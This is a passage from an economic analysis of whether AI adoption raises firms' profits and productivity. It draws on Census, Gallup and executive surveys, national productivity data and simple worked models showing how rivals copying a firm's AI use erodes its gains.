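| More output at the old price | 1,100 | $1,200 | $1,320,000 | $1,030,000 | $290,000 |
| More output, and rivals use AI too | 1,100 | $1,080 | $1,188,000 | $1,030,000 | $158,000 |

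In the second row, the partner who signs every return can't check more than 1,000, so the time saved doesn't let the firm sell more returns. In the last row, competitors have bought the same tools and cut their prices by 10 percent to win customers. The firm now makes less profit than before it used AI, and its customers save $120 on each return. Giving up the tools wouldn't help, because the firm would then sell 1,000 returns at $1,080 and make only $80,000.

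Studies of single tasks have found large productivity gains. Baily and colleagues cite research in which an AI assistant made call-centre staff 14 percent more productive, and another study in which programmers finished tasks almost 56 percent faster. These studies tested early tools, much weaker than those of 2026. Even so, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that a gain on one task can disappear if the bottleneck is elsewhere. If writing code takes 30 percent of the time needed to deliver a new feature, cutting that part by 56 percent shortens the whole job by only 17 percent. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that some data are based on the assumption that employees use all the time they save productively.

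A firm can also profit by doing the same work with fewer people, but few businesses say they have done this. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7 percent said it had made no difference, 2.3 percent said it had increased employment and 2.0 percent said it had reduced it. If a firm's wage bill stays the same, the time it saves can add to profit only by leading to more or better output.

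### How many firms and employees use AI

In the Census Bureau's latest figures, 25.0 percent of American businesses use AI and 28.2 percent expect to be using it within six months, as Lichtenberg reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share using AI is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. In retail it was about 14 percent in May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

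The survey asks whether the business used AI in any of its functions during the last two weeks. A shop whose owner drafted one advertisement with a chatbot therefore counts the same as a bank that rebuilt its customer service around AI. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and the broader question raised the share of businesses reporting AI use from about 10 to about 18 percent. Roughly half of the apparent growth since then comes from the new wording. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that the questionnaire changed again on 19 October 2026. Because of an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence", with the old name in brackets, so the latest figure may not be quite comparable with earlier ones either.

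Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. In Willison's average of six surveys up to early October, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with between 21 and 24 percent in each size group below 50 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census data from November 2025 to January 2026, found that the 18 percent of firms that used AI accounted for 32 percent of employment. Of these firms, 57 percent used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the survey listed.

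Gallup, a polling company, surveys employees rather than firms. Its figures, cited by Baily and colleagues, show that half of American employees had used AI at work by the fourth quarter of 2025, but only 13 percent used it daily. Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in how much they collaborated or in their mental effort. Another Gallup report, Jones's *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (2026), found that AI users were more likely to have good jobs already, which makes it harder to tell what AI did for them.

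A small share of workers accounts for most of the time saved by AI. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. A third of the workers surveyed said AI saved them at least an hour a week. Only 9 percent said it saved them eight hours or more, but they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. These are workers' own estimates, and they don't show what anyone did with the time.

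### What executives report

Baily and colleagues quote a 2025 survey finding by the consulting firm McKinsey that more than 80 percent of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings before interest and tax. A large share of respondents still said AI had lowered costs in some business functions. These savings may be too small to show in a whole company's earnings.

The finding doesn't include the size of the effect, so the remaining firms may have gained a little or a lot. The finding also predates the much stronger models of 2026. Executives can't observe what profit would have been without AI, and they may prefer to believe that a project was worth its cost.

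McKinsey's respondents are also unusual. Baily and colleagues explain that McKinsey surveys companies it can easily reach, and that large corporations make up much of the sample. In November 2025, 88 percent of its respondents used AI, compared with 17 percent in the Census Bureau's representative sample four months later. Because most businesses didn't use AI, the share of all businesses that had seen a tangible effect on earnings was probably far below a fifth.

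*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Most of the executives used AI themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

They expected larger gains over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise their firm's output by 0.8 percent, cut employment by 0.7 percent and raise productivity by 1.4 percent. Almost half of the productivity gain would come from employing fewer people, and productivity would rise by less than half a percent a year. Employees, unlike their bosses, expected AI to increase employment, by 0.5 percent.

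American executives were more positive in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). They reported productivity gains and expected the largest future gains in finance and highly skilled services. But the measured gains were smaller than those they perceived. Wishful thinking and falling prices may each explain part of the difference. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer a service firm's output from its revenue. In the last row of the accounting example, employees do 10 percent more work but bring in 1 percent less revenue, so the firm could look slightly less productive.

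### Comparing users with similar firms

Comparing firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not is a better test than asking executives. The research on call-centre staff and programmers compared workers in this way. Whole firms are harder to compare because they choose whether to adopt AI, and Yotzov and colleagues found that younger and more productive firms use it more. As with computers, comparing each firm with its own past removes the effect of a lasting advantage, but not the effect of management that improves at the same time as the firm adopts AI.

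Even a perfect comparison of this kind could give the wrong impression of profits. Once its rivals have AI, the accounting firm makes $158,000 with the tools and would make $80,000 without them. A study comparing it with an otherwise identical firm that hadn't adopted AI would correctly find a difference of $78,000. But the firm's profit is $42,000 lower than before AI arrived. The comparison measures what one firm gains by adopting AI when others have, and it can't show whether the industry as a whole earns more.

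### Furman and the national productivity figures

If AI had made many firms much more productive, national statistics should show some trace of it. The Harvard economist Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, wrote in November in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that he believed AI was starting to raise productivity a little, but that the signs were "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent with the stock-market boom that came with it. Those gains come from extra spending by companies and shareholders, so they aren't evidence that firms using AI have become more efficient.

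In July, Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that firms fall roughly into three groups. Some have become less productive for now because they employ people to work out how to use AI, without much result yet. Most haven't seriously applied it. Perhaps 10 percent have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. He thought AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. For comparison, if a tenth of the economy became 5 percent more productive and nothing else changed, national productivity would rise by half a percent. Large gains at a few firms can therefore coexist with weak national figures, and the first group's temporary losses, the start of a J-curve, would offset some of those gains.

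Researchers disagree about whether gains from AI are visible in productivity data yet. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, aleximas took a large upward revision of the American data in early 2026 as a sign of such gains. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that productivity growth had mostly picked up before generative AI spread, and that AI's effect was probably still small. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that total factor productivity, or output relative to all the labour and equipment used, had fallen in 2026.

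Soto and colleagues found that productivity grew faster in the industries most exposed to AI, such as information and finance, but the trends in more and less exposed industries had been fairly steady over time. This supports the sceptics, because an AI effect would be more convincing if the gap in growth had widened since AI arrived.

### What copying does to the payback time

Suppose a firm spends 100 on AI tools and reorganisation and saves 60 a year until its rivals copy it. Competition then cuts prices by the full amount of the saving. If the tools last four years, the result depends almost entirely on when that happens:

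| | Saving the firm keeps over four years | Result after the outlay | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals copy after one year | 60 | −40 | never |
| Rivals copy after one year, but prices fall by only half the saving | 150 | +50 | 28 months |
| Rivals copy after four years | 240 | +140 | 20 months |

The technology cuts the firm's costs by 240 over the four years in every row. If copying removes the whole gain, the firm needs a 20-month head start to break even. If rivals copy after one year and prices fall by the full saving, customers receive 180 of the 240. Some of the benefit of Watt's engines likewise went to copper buyers.

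The rivals may earn nothing on their investment either. A rival that spends 100 to copy the first firm ends up with the same yearly profit as before. But if it doesn't copy, it has to match the lower price while its own costs stay the same, and it loses 60 a year. Spending on AI can therefore make sense for every firm in an industry even if it leaves them all with less money than they started with.

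AI developers sell the same tools to every firm, so buying one gives little advantage by itself. A head start has to come from something slower to copy, such as retrained staff, the firm's own data or a new product. Fast booking systems like SABRE took about a decade to become normal at large airlines. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, gains came mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than lower costs. That may be good for profits, because rivals can usually match a price sooner than a product. But some of the higher demand may come from customers taken from other firms, which adds nothing to the industry's total profits.

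### How much firms have to reorganise

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the ability of the models will. They expect the models to keep improving quickly. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. The next gain therefore has to come from changing how companies and regulators test drugs. They also see a growing gap between AI's results on tasks whose answers are easy to check and its results on open-ended tasks, which make up much of a manager's work.

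AI agents, which carry out long tasks and operate software themselves, may need less reorganisation than earlier technologies did. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, and many early customers of IBM's System/360 spent a long time converting programs and learning to run the new machines. An agent can follow instructions in ordinary language, work with the software a firm already has, and do part of the conversion itself. Baily and colleagues describe agents that make medical appointments and submit insurance claims, and programming tools that read and change files on their own. Lichtenberg reports that firms have also adopted AI faster than they planned, with the share using it 2.3 percentage points above what businesses had predicted six months earlier.

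But Soto and colleagues note that before an agent can move from a single task to a complete workflow, it needs reliable and often expensive links to the firm's own systems. Somebody also has to decide which records the agent may change, check its work and answer for its mistakes. Furman told Yicai that firms use only a small part of what existing models can do, which suggests that the models' ability isn't what holds most firms back. The evidence so far therefore fits Kapoor and colleagues' view better. It is weaker for the newest agents, because the three years that Yotzov and colleagues asked about ended in early 2026.

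If agents do make reorganisation easier, firms won't necessarily profit more, because their rivals can reorganise more easily too. In the copying example, suppose an agent cuts the outlay from 100 to 40, but rivals catch up after six months instead of four years. The firm saves only 30 before prices fall, so it loses 10 overall. It would have earned 140 from the slower, more expensive change. Its customers, however, would start to benefit three and a half years sooner.
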